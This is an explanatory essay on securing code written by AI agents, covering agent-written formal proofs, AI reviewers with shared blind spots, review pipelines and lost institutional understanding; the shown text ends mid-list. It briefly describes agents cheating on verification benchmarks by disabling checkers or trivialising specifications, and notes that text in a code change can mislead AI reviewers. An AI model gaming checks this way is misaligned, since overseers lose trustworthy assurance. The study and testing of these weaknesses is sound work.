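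The product is compatible with StrongDM's original rules because the key proves only human approval, though it may look like a retreat from "hands off". Neither Delinea's announcement of the completed purchase nor Yubico's announcement mentions whether the AI team still follows those rules. McCarthy has since left to found a company called Diffusion, and his conference biography on Sched describes its business as software factories for "high-consequence settings". HumanLayer, by contrast, tried working without reading code in July 2025, and Horthy now recommends bringing back human review.

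None of these accounts reports how many vulnerabilities an outside tester found in the factory's software. StrongDM's experience therefore shows that a small team can build security software this way, but not how secure the software is.

### Proving that Alice can't read Bob's file

Formal verification is the best reply to the problem of unread code, because a proof can cover every possible input and doesn't depend on trusting the author. It starts with a rule written in logic. For the download function, the rule could be:

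```text
for all users u, files f and database states s:
    download(u, f, s) ≠ refused   →   owner(f, s) = u
```

The arrow means "implies". Whatever the database contains, if the function gives file *f* to user *u*, then *u* must own *f*. A proof tool checks whether the code always satisfies this rule. In the original five lines, nothing rules out a file with a different owner, so the proof fails. Some tools would also produce a counterexample, with Alice as *u* and Bob's file 1042 as *f*. In the repaired version, the function can reach its last line only if the logged-in user owns the file, so the proof succeeds. If an agent later deletes the check, the proof fails again.

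The proof would also fail for the patch that trusts the web address, provided *u* means the logged-in user. If the agent that wrote the patch also defined *u* as the number in the address, the proof would succeed and the file would still leak.

This rule covers only one function. Alice might see parts of Bob's file through the site's search page, a preview image or an error message. "User A can never read user B's file" is really a rule about the whole website, and computer scientists call the usual way of expressing it noninterference:

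```text
for all states s and t that differ only in files Alice may not read,
and for every sequence of requests r that Alice can make:
    what Alice sees after r in s  =  what Alice sees after r in t
```

If Alice may not read Bob's tax return, nothing on her screen may change when Bob changes a number in it. This rule still lets Bob's accountant see the return, whereas the simpler rule would lock the accountant out. It is also much harder to prove, because every function that Alice can reach has to obey it.

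Specialist teams have proved properties of important software for years. Philipp's examples include seL4, an operating-system kernel, and HACL*, a library whose encryption code runs in Firefox and the Linux kernel. Apple found a defect while verifying its implementation of new encryption standards. The method has remained rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand, which takes far more work than writing the program. If agents can write the proofs, a company could have people read only the rules the code must satisfy and have the proof tool check the code against them.

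### How well agents write proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models could turn a formal specification into a program with a proof. They tested nine models in three languages built for such proofs and gave each model up to five attempts on most tasks.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
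| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The higher figures in the paper's summary combine successes from all nine models, so a team using one model should expect a lower success rate. Most tasks also involved a single function with a solution of under 100 lines. The models date from 2025, and progress had been rapid. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the model was given the program and only had to complete the proof, the best single-model success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

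Bursuc and colleagues blocked several ways of cheating, including switching off the proof checker and replacing the required result with `true`. They then read a random sample of the successes. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in about a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but didn't establish what was originally intended.

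Newer agents can handle much larger programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects based on real software. The agents had to write 743 functions in total and prove 2,705 specifications. The best agent fully solved 27 projects (63%) but proved no specifications on the hardest ones. Every agent failed on ten of the projects, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs.

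The agents failed mostly on rules that span several modules, because they tried to prove each rule on its own instead of building up shared results. Noninterference for a website is such a rule, so agents may do well at proving that one function checks ownership but much worse at proving that no route through the site leaks a file.

A person checking the specifications would also have a lot to read, because there are between three and four per function. They might still be easier to check than the code, but reading them well takes skills that few web developers have.

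Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code broke it, and this exposed several specification errors that manual review had missed. Such proofs can't reveal a missing rule, however, because code can satisfy a specification that never mentions ownership without checking ownership at all. One way to look for such omissions is to break the program on purpose, for example by deleting the ownership check, and see whether the proof still succeeds.

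Agents no longer seem to need specialised software to write proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, got better results than purpose-built systems when given whole lemmas (intermediate steps in a larger proof) to prove. *RAIN* (2026), which presents an agent designed for proofs in the Rocq language, claims lower costs than strong general agents but only competitive results.

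When a trusted program already exists, it can serve as the specification for a new version. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote programs to run faster and proved that each new version behaved like the original. This avoids the need to write a separate specification, but the new version keeps any mistakes in the original's behaviour. For example, if a download function let one user download another user's file without permission, a faster version proved equivalent would do the same.

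### What 49,280 proofs covered

Philipp's project is the closest of these to commercial security work. It produced about 78,000 lines of SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proofs. The code includes encryption routines and software for secure connections. The proof tool proved 49,280 statements about the code, about a tenth of which concerned a component that a person had written.

Most of the proofs established much less than that total suggests. The proofs showed that a few encryption routines compute the right result. For every secure-connection protocol and all the quantum-resistant encryption, they ruled out only run-time errors, such as reading outside the available memory. Ruling out such errors would have prevented the OpenSC flaw, but a program without them can still give a file to the wrong person.

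The proofs missed an error in the agents' software for SSH, the standard method of remote login. Both ends of an SSH connection compute their encryption keys by putting the same values in a fixed order and scrambling them. An agent swapped two of the values, but every proof succeeded because none concerned the order. When the team tried the software with OpenSSH, an independent program, the opening exchange appeared to work, but the connection failed at the first encrypted message. Testing the software only against another copy of itself would not have revealed the error, because both ends would have made the same swap.

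Philipp estimates that the agents needed 20 to 40 times less human work than verification by hand. He bases this on one comparison, which he calls illustrative. A junior developer spent about six weeks on a similar FrodoKEM implementation, while a supervisor spent about six hours directing the agents. Even a fivefold saving would make verification practical for much more software, though the specifications would still need checking.

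### What a proof takes on trust

A successful proof still depends on several things outside it:

- **The specification.** Somebody has to compare it with what customers, the law or a published standard require. In Philipp's project, agents wrote most specifications and a person reviewed them.
- **The checker.** A mistake in the proof tool could let a false proof through. So could an assumption that an agent has slipped in, which is why Ye and colleagues accept only a fixed list of assumptions.
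- **The compiler.** The proof concerns the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's output. Philipp's team used an ordinary compiler that nobody has verified. Verified compilers exist, but even the verified one that agents wrote had unproved parts, and testing there exposed defects that agents then repaired.
- **The hardware.** Most proofs assume that memory keeps its contents and that one program can't learn another's secrets from how long an operation takes. Philipp's team used separate tools to test some encryption routines for timing leaks, but it couldn't prove that there were none.

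The environment matters most for the download function. Its proof assumes that the login system has correctly identified Alice, that the database records the right owner for each file, and that customers can reach the files only through the website. If one line in a configuration file makes the storage folder public, Alice can read Bob's tax return without calling the function, even though the proof is still valid.

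## When AI reviews code written by AI

A company whose engineers no longer read its code can have a second AI system read it instead. Unlike a test or a proof, a reviewer can object to something that nobody wrote down, such as the missing ownership check in the download function. The protection this gives depends on how often the author makes a flaw and how often the reviewer misses that author's flaws:

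```text
P(flaw ships) = P(author makes it)
                × P(reviewer misses it, given that this author made it)
```

Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a vulnerability, and the AI reviewer misses 30% of vulnerabilities in general. If it also misses 30% of this agent's, 3% of changes ship with a vulnerability. But the agent and the reviewer may share blind spots, which are kinds of vulnerability that both miss for the same reason. If shared blind spots raise the reviewer's miss rate on this agent's vulnerabilities to 70%, then 7% of changes ship with one. A general test wouldn't reveal this problem, because the reviewer would still find 70% of the vulnerabilities in it.

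A second reviewer multiplies the result by one more factor, the chance that it misses a flaw the first reviewer has already missed:

| Miss rate on this author's flaws | One reviewer | Two reviewers, unrelated misses | Two reviewers, identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% ship | 0.9% ship | 3% ship |
| 70% | 7% ship | 4.9% ship | 7% ship |

A model that can detect SQL injection will usually avoid writing it, so the flaws left in its code tend to be ones it can't detect, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss them too. This doesn't always happen. When Sun and colleagues asked models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the flaw 69.9% of the time.

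### Programs that fail together

Researchers first studied this problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about three runs in a million. Failures are independent when one version's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail.

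In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

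Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove one-off slips and leave the common misconceptions behind. If so, the flaws left after automatic checks are the ones a code reviewer is most likely to miss too.

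Their experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. But it does show that different people's mistakes aren't independent either, so it would be unfair to reject AI reviewers merely because their mistakes overlap with those of the AI that wrote the code.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Monperrus also wrote the case against human review. The researchers combined five agent tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest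 circle that contains them.

The agents' programs exceeded the number of shared failures expected by chance by a smaller factor than the students' programs did, but this doesn't show that the agents' programs fail more independently. One agent's program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others make up most of the 115 expected shared failures.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Most of that reduction came from outvoting the very bad program. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but in each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. This suggests there was a group of hard inputs on which voting couldn't correct the failures.

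Using different models reduces shared failures more than changing the instructions does. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the benefit of truly independent failures when the programs came from a mix of models, but 24% when they came from the same model. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed value, which attackers often try first. Most of the models were small or old, and they were writing code rather than reviewing it, so these figures are only a rough guide to current AI reviewers.

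### Why one objection should be enough

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using a reviewer model from another company should therefore help, but perhaps less as models improve.

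When models disagree, a majority vote can discard a correct answer that only a few of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

A company can catch more flaws with several reviewers by blocking a change when any one of them objects than by putting the change to a vote. Monperrus's proposal to require agreement would do this. A single reviewer can prove a flaw exists. If one logs in as Alice and downloads Bob's tax return, the function is insecure even if 14 others approved it.

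The drawback of this rule is false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of safe changes, and their errors are unrelated, together they will block 54% of safe changes. Developers would soon start to ignore the objections, so a company that uses this rule needs a quick way to tell which ones are right.

### Whether models favour their own code

A model might also recognise a flaw in its own code and still rate the code too highly. The evidence for a general bias of this kind is weak. *Style, Not Self* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solution 63% and 64% of the time. Much of the difference between Claude's rate and theirs came from a preference for code with documentation, and the researchers found no significant self-preference after removing such surface features.

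Research on other kinds of text has produced similar results. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models showed no detectable preference for their own writing over that of other models. It also cites a study of 20 models in which eight favoured their own output and nine were biased against it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) finds little or no sign that models resist changing their own drafts when a program has already verified that a correction is right.

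How leniently a model reviews its own code seems to depend more on the conversation in which the review takes place than on whether the model is told it wrote the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code patches and other actions. The models often judged a patch more leniently in the conversation in which they had written it than in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. A company can easily avoid this problem by starting every review in a new conversation, but that won't give the reviewer any knowledge the code's author lacked.

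### How many errors AI reviewers find

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured missed errors and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Several models then reviewed them, including Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session.

In the code, Claude found 37% of the planted errors, and 47% of its findings matched a planted error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the advantage of seeing the original request, found 40% of the planted errors, and 36% of its findings matched one. The other findings weren't all false alarms, because Song counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms too.

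Both models were much worse at finding omissions than factual errors. Across all 30 items, Claude found 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing functions, and GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. The missing ownership check in the download function is also an omission, so a model doing a general review might easily overlook it, as people overlooked the unchecked quantity in the Zurich experiment.

Song also compared pairs of reviews, in which the reviewers saw only the finished item:

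| Reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |

After the first Claude review, a second one found only eight more errors, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. Part of that difference is due to GPT-5.4's greater skill, since it found 64 errors by itself, and the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, about 54 of the 150 errors would have escaped both models, but 65 did.

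These numbers are rough. Song worked alone and matched findings to errors with a program that can give credit for a comment on the right line even if it describes the wrong problem. The pair in the table was among the best of several runs. Most of the errors weren't vulnerabilities, the models are no longer the newest, and no people reviewed the same items. Still, if a company's AI reviewer performed anything like this, treating one AI review as proof of safety would be a large risk.

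### Anthropic's review stage

The review process that Clinton described in August 2026 addresses several of these weaknesses. When somebody opens a pull request at Anthropic, several agents review it automatically. Each has a narrow focus and can look up related information, including past incidents. The process also includes conventional static analysers and a round of tests for security rules.

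Agents must also write a proof that each finding is valid. Clinton doesn't define "proof", but for the download function it could be a record showing that Alice's request returned Bob's file. Requiring proof should reduce false alarms and make it practical to block a change on a single objection. It may also keep agents from reporting real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, such as one that appears only when two requests arrive at the same instant.

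New AI reviewers begin with a trial period that Anthropic calls shadow mode. A person must approve their comments until the reviewers have earned trust, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. After that, people read only a sample of the changes the reviewers approve, weighted toward riskier ones.

Sampling will catch few flaws. If people read 5% of the approved changes and notice half the flaws in them, they will find one in 40 of the flaws the agents missed. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how many flaws the agents miss. If people find six flaws in 400 sampled approvals, and they notice about half of the flaws, then the sample contained roughly 12 flaws, or three per 100 changes. The estimate will be too low if the flaws agents miss are also unusually hard for people to see.

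According to Clinton, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has grown from 16% to 54% as the proofs have increased confidence in the findings. This share measures how often reviewers make substantive comments, not how accurate those comments are. It could also have grown because changes became larger or contained more mistakes. The other 46% of pull requests may be clean, or the reviewers may have missed something.

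### Whether separate agents have separate blind spots

Clinton argues for using several narrow agents instead of one general reviewer because they "do not share biases and blindspots". This is a strong reason, but he offers no measurements to support it.

Narrow instructions probably do help focus a reviewer's attention, as one sentence about security did for the human reviewers in Zurich. An agent assigned only to review permissions should be more likely to check what happens when Alice asks for Bob's file.

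But if the agents all run on Claude, as they appear to, they have the same underlying knowledge. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the prompt barely reduced shared failures, and in Song's, a second Claude review added little. Neither experiment divided the work among specialists, so Anthropic's arrangement could still bring a real benefit, but the results make it very likely that the agents share some blind spots. Monperrus accepts that a reviewer may miss the flaws that an author from the same model family tends to produce, and he recommends models specialised in security for the final check. Text inside a code change can also mislead an AI reviewer, and agents that run on the same model may be misled in the same way.

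Clinton also argues that separate agents can catch each other's mistakes. This is hard to combine with giving each agent a narrow focus. If only one agent checks permissions and it overlooks a missing ownership check, the others are unlikely to notice. Five specialists would then protect against this flaw about as well as one reviewer. If all five check permissions, they can catch each other's mistakes, but they are also more likely to miss the same things.

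Anthropic could test the claim using the malicious changes its security team already plants. It could publish which agents missed which changes and compare the overlap with what chance would produce. It could also add a reviewer from another company, since a laboratory that uses its own model to both write and review code gives up the main source of difference these studies have found.

### A third of past bugs

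Anthropic reported in June 2026 that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. This is impressive because Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs. However, it supports adding an AI reviewer to the existing process much more strongly than it supports removing people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers catch 60 of 100 bugs and the other 40 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 40 would reduce the incidents to about 27. If the company then stopped human review, the result would depend on how many of the original 60 the AI reviewer also catches. If it caught 80% of them, the other 12 would get through, for a total of about 39 incidents, almost as many as with human review alone. Anthropic hasn't published the share of bugs caught by engineers that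 its AI reviewer also catches, which is the figure needed to settle whether AI review could replace human review.

The analysis also appears to concern code that people wrote, since Anthropic attributes the mistakes to its engineers. If so, it measures how often Claude misses flaws in human-written code. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and it could miss a larger share of the flaws in code it wrote itself.

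About two-thirds of the bugs would still have reached production. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms there were, and it doesn't distinguish security flaws from outages. The analysis covers only bugs that caused an incident, so it leaves out any leak that nobody noticed.

The test may also have been easier because Anthropic's current reviewers can consult records of past incidents. If they had access to those records during the analysis, they may have read about the bugs they were supposed to find. Neither Anthropic nor Clinton explains how the company guarded against this.

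### Intercom's automatic approvals

Clinton reports that Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. If both figures cover periods of equal length, downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds.

This is good evidence that a company can approve some changes automatically without making its service less reliable. It can't show that the approvals caused the improvement, because Intercom may have improved its tests or its recovery from failures at the same time. People may still have approved the other 81% of pull requests, which could include nearly all of the risky ones.

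Downtime, like the revert rate, is a weak measure of security, because a company could leak every document it holds without any downtime. To learn whether automatic approval affects security, Intercom would have to ask experts to attack a sample of automatically approved changes and a similar sample of changes approved by people, then compare the number of vulnerabilities found in each.

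## What an organisation loses when nobody knows the code

If AI systems write and review a company's code, its people can end up running software that none of them has read. They may not notice what they have lost until, say, an attacker is copying customers' files and somebody has to decide within minutes what to switch off.

Institutional understanding is what an organisation's people know about how their software works, why its makers built it that way, and how to change it safely. For example, when Alice asks for Bob's file, the repaired download function replies with status 404, "not found", even though the file exists. An engineer might change this to 403, "forbidden", because it sounds more accurate, but Alice could then learn which file numbers are in use by trying them one after another. To avoid this mistake, someone on the team has to know that the 404 reply is deliberately misleading.

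Documentation could record why code was written a certain way, but it prevents a harmful change only if the person making the change finds the note, believes it and sees that it applies. An excellent security engineer who is new to the company knows how web permissions usually work, but not that a particular customer's accountant has to be able to open that customer's files. Owning the code doesn't guarantee that anyone at the company understands it. Engineers used to learn some of what they knew about the code by reviewing it, so a company that automates review also loses that way of learning.

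### Naur's two compiler teams

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic argument that a program's text doesn't hold everything its maintainers need. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he held that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how the program solves the problem at hand, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify how it is written, and see how to change the program to meet a new demand.

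His best-known evidence is the story of a compiler that one team, group A, had written and another, group B, wanted to extend to handle a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the complete code, thorough documentation and group A's advice. Yet Naur reports that in several major cases group B's proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead suggested patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw the problem instantly and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

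This is one anecdote, and the people who judged group B's patches had created the original design. It is still a good counterexample to the idea that a capable team with all the files has everything it needs.

Naur also wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, although the program may go on running and producing useful results. People discover the death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Owners can often choose when to change ordinary software, but an attacker may determine when security-critical code has to change.

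### Bainbridge's operators

Two years before Naur's paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial plant can expand the operator's problems rather than eliminate them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including unforeseen emergencies. But people learn how a plant behaves by running it. An operator who only watches gets little practice and then has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

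Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of automated plants had learned their trade by hand, so their success was a poor guide to how the next generation would do. Most engineers who now supervise coding agents learned by writing and debugging code themselves. Good early results at companies like Anthropic may therefore depend partly on skills that the new way of working doesn't teach.

*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked at three fields that depend on complex technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. More recently, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4%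 of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. If the decline was real, a few months of AI assistance were enough to weaken a skill the doctors had practised for years.

Bainbridge considered simulators as one remedy, and software companies can use them more cheaply than chemical plants can. A company could deliberately break a copy of its website and ask engineers to find the fault without AI. But Bainbridge pointed out that a simulation can't include faults nobody has thought of.

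### Tracing a theft through the document store

Suppose agents have maintained the document website for two years. At two in the morning, one account starts downloading a file every second, in numerical order.

To catch a theft of files, someone has to tell it from a normal export. An engineer who knows the customers may remember that an accounting firm exports all its clients' files at the end of each quarter. Without that knowledge, the person on duty might mistake a theft for a routine export, or cut off the accountants in the week their clients' tax returns are due.

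Finding the cause is harder. The download function checks ownership and passes its tests, so the theft looks impossible. But six months earlier, an agent added an exception so that the nightly backup could copy everyone's files. The function skips the ownership check if a request carries the label "backup", and the thief has discovered it. An engineer who remembered the exception would look there at once. If the search takes two hours longer without that engineer, the thief gets another 7,200 files.

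The obvious repair, deleting the exception, stops the thief but also stops the backups, and the company may find that out only months later, when it needs to restore a lost file. It would be safer to give the backup program its own secret key and then delete the exception. But if the program that makes preview images relies on the same exception, the previews will fail, and an engineer under pressure may put the exception back.

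Switching off the whole website would take hardly any understanding of the code and would end the theft within a minute. That is often the right first move for a document store. A hospital or a power company may not be able to shut down, and even the document store eventually has to come back online with the flaw repaired and the backups running.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

Whether engineers can do this work after years of delegating to AI depends partly on what they learn while delegating. The most relevant experiment is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which Anthropic published although the company had no commercial reason to want the result.

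The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had to complete two short tasks using Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could produce the correct solution on request, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

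The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill an engineer needs most in an incident. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. People who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which may be how they learned to debug.

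Results within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task, or kept asking the assistant to fix their errors, averaged less than 40%. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged at least 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. But participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

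The experiment was small and measured learning only minutes after a short task. It involved a chat assistant, but a coding agent does more of the work, so engineers may learn even less when using one. The experiment also tested knowledge of a public library, Trio, rather than of why a company had built its own software in a certain way. An engineer can look up Trio's rules more easily than the history of a backup exception.

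A much larger trial in schools suggests that the assistant's design also matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when its users later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. A version that offered hints prepared with teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm. A company could likewise set up its agents to question junior engineers about a change before merging it, though this would slow the engineers down, and companies mostly buy agents for speed.

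### Code that ships before anyone understands it

Surveys suggest that engineers often deploy AI-written code without fully understanding it, although the best figures come from Undo, a company that sells debugging software. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the survey's finding that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineering teams fully understand it.

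That number comes without a matching figure for human-written code. Few teams fully understand all the code their colleagues write, so the same leaders might have given a high figure for that as well. They were also estimating what their engineers understood, which they could not easily observe.

In the same survey, 81% of the leaders reported a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. A large company has many incidents and now uses AI for much of its code, so it is almost inevitable that some incidents will be linked to AI. It doesn't follow that the company would have had fewer incidents without AI.

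In the result most relevant to incident response, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. One such mistake was enough for a "yes", so the figure suggests that nearly all of these companies have had the problem at least once, but it doesn't measure how often AI diagnoses are wrong. In the document store, a confident but wrong diagnosis could lead the engineer to rewrite the login page while the downloads continued.

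The leaders said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Stokel-Walker attributes the long debugging hours largely to code that teams don't yet understand, but the survey can't establish that. If AI writes code faster, engineers will spend fewer hours producing it even if debugging takes as long as before.

### Where the next experts come from

Engineers usually come to know a system well over several years, starting with small fixes that agents now do well. If companies stop hiring beginners for this work, they may run short of experienced people a decade later.

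In August, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their "Canaries" study of US employment under the title *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, which include software development, was 19% below that of their peers.

Economists disagree about the cause. AI may be doing work that companies used to give to beginners, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, before coding agents existed. The Stanford team tried to rule out such explanations in the 2025 version of the study by comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, because a firm short of money should cut both. This helps, but a firm that had hired too many programmers would cut them first even without AI.

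*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared US firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the others, mainly through reduced hiring rather than dismissals. This is more direct evidence of AI's effect, although early adopters may have had other reasons to hire differently.

Knowing whether AI or interest rates caused the fall in hiring helps predict whether hiring will recover, but a missing cohort reduces the supply of experts equally in both cases. Even a recovery might not solve the problem if new recruits delegate everything and learn as little as the study participants who handed the whole task to AI. Companies may also need fewer experts as AI improves, so a smaller supply might not lead to a shortage. It would be risky for any one company to count on that, because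 it can't hire people with ten years' experience of its own software from elsewhere.

### Whether agents can supply the understanding

An AI agent could answer several of the questions in the document-store incident faster than an engineer. Within minutes it could list everything that uses the backup exception and find the change that introduced it. Naur's story is also weaker evidence against agents than it first appears. Group B overlooked facilities that the documentation described at length, while an agent can reread all the documentation before every change.

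Agents are less dependable at explaining why code is the way it is. An agent could probably guess the reason for the misleading 404, because many websites do the same, but not an agreement that the sales team once made with an accounting firm. If nobody wrote the agreement down, the agent may invent a plausible reason, and an engineer who doesn't know the system will find it hard to tell that the reason is invented. Engineers who rely on explanations on demand also need the AI system to be available during the incident.

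Defenders of AI can fairly object that most organisations never understood their code in the first place. Employees and contractors leave, and old programs stay in use after everyone who wrote them has gone. Stokel-Walker notes that often only experienced engineers know how a large company's older software fits together. The company can lose that knowledge whenever one of them retires, even if it doesn't use AI.

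The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a failure of this kind in January 2023, in a system that sends safety notices to pilots. Parts of the system were up to 30 years old. According to a person familiar with the agency's review, quoted in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by* (2023), two people working for a contractor had apparently introduced errors into the system's core data. Technicians switched to the backup, but it relied on the same damaged data and also failed. The FAA halted departures for roughly 90 minutes. An AI agent asked to trace where the backup got its data might have found this weakness years earlier.

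Writing down what code is meant to do can also be better than relying on memory. Suppose the team records that the download function must not reveal which files exist, and adds a test that fails if the reply to Alice ever changes from 404. The rule is then still on record after everyone who knew it has left, and the test automatically stops a careless change. Human programmers often left no explanation of their code. Working with agents could improve the written record, because people have to put what they want into words, and a company can keep those instructions.

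But written records preserve only what somebody thought to write down. They also give nobody practice in handling an emergency, so they address Naur's concern better than Bainbridge's. A sensible company would record its rules and keep a few people who work closely enough with each critical system to notice when the record is wrong.

A team could also rewrite the old program instead of trying to understand it. Naur thought that rebuilding the theory of a dead program from its text was so difficult that a new team should usually discard the text and solve the problem afresh. The 11-day conversion of Bun suggests that agents have made this advice practical. People can learn the new design if they take part in the rewrite. If agents do all the work, nobody will understand the new program either, and it may lack the accountants' export.

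### Microsoft's email outage

After two large failures in November 2026, commentators asked whether companies had already lost too much understanding of their own systems. On November 12, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed worldwide, and the disruption lasted nearly a day. While engineers were still working on the outage, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* raised the possibility of "comprehension debt", where no engineer fully understands a system when it fails in a new way.

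Microsoft denied that AI was responsible. Its statement of November 13, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Declares Code Red After Nearly 24-Hour Outage Hit Users Worldwide* (2026), described "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". The company hadn't finished its review by then, but it also ruled out AI tools in its final findings, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft sells AI coding tools and has an interest in this conclusion, but the press accounts that followed don't contradict it.

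Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers, which pass traffic to its email service, Exchange Online. Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage in public, traced the defect to a fix Microsoft had prepared specially for those servers. He called the problem "lock contention", according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A lock lets only one part of a program use shared data at a time, while the others wait. With more processor cores, more work can end up waiting for the same lock. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

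The fix began rolling out in July and caused no trouble for more than three months. Then three ordinary conditions coincided:

- About 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
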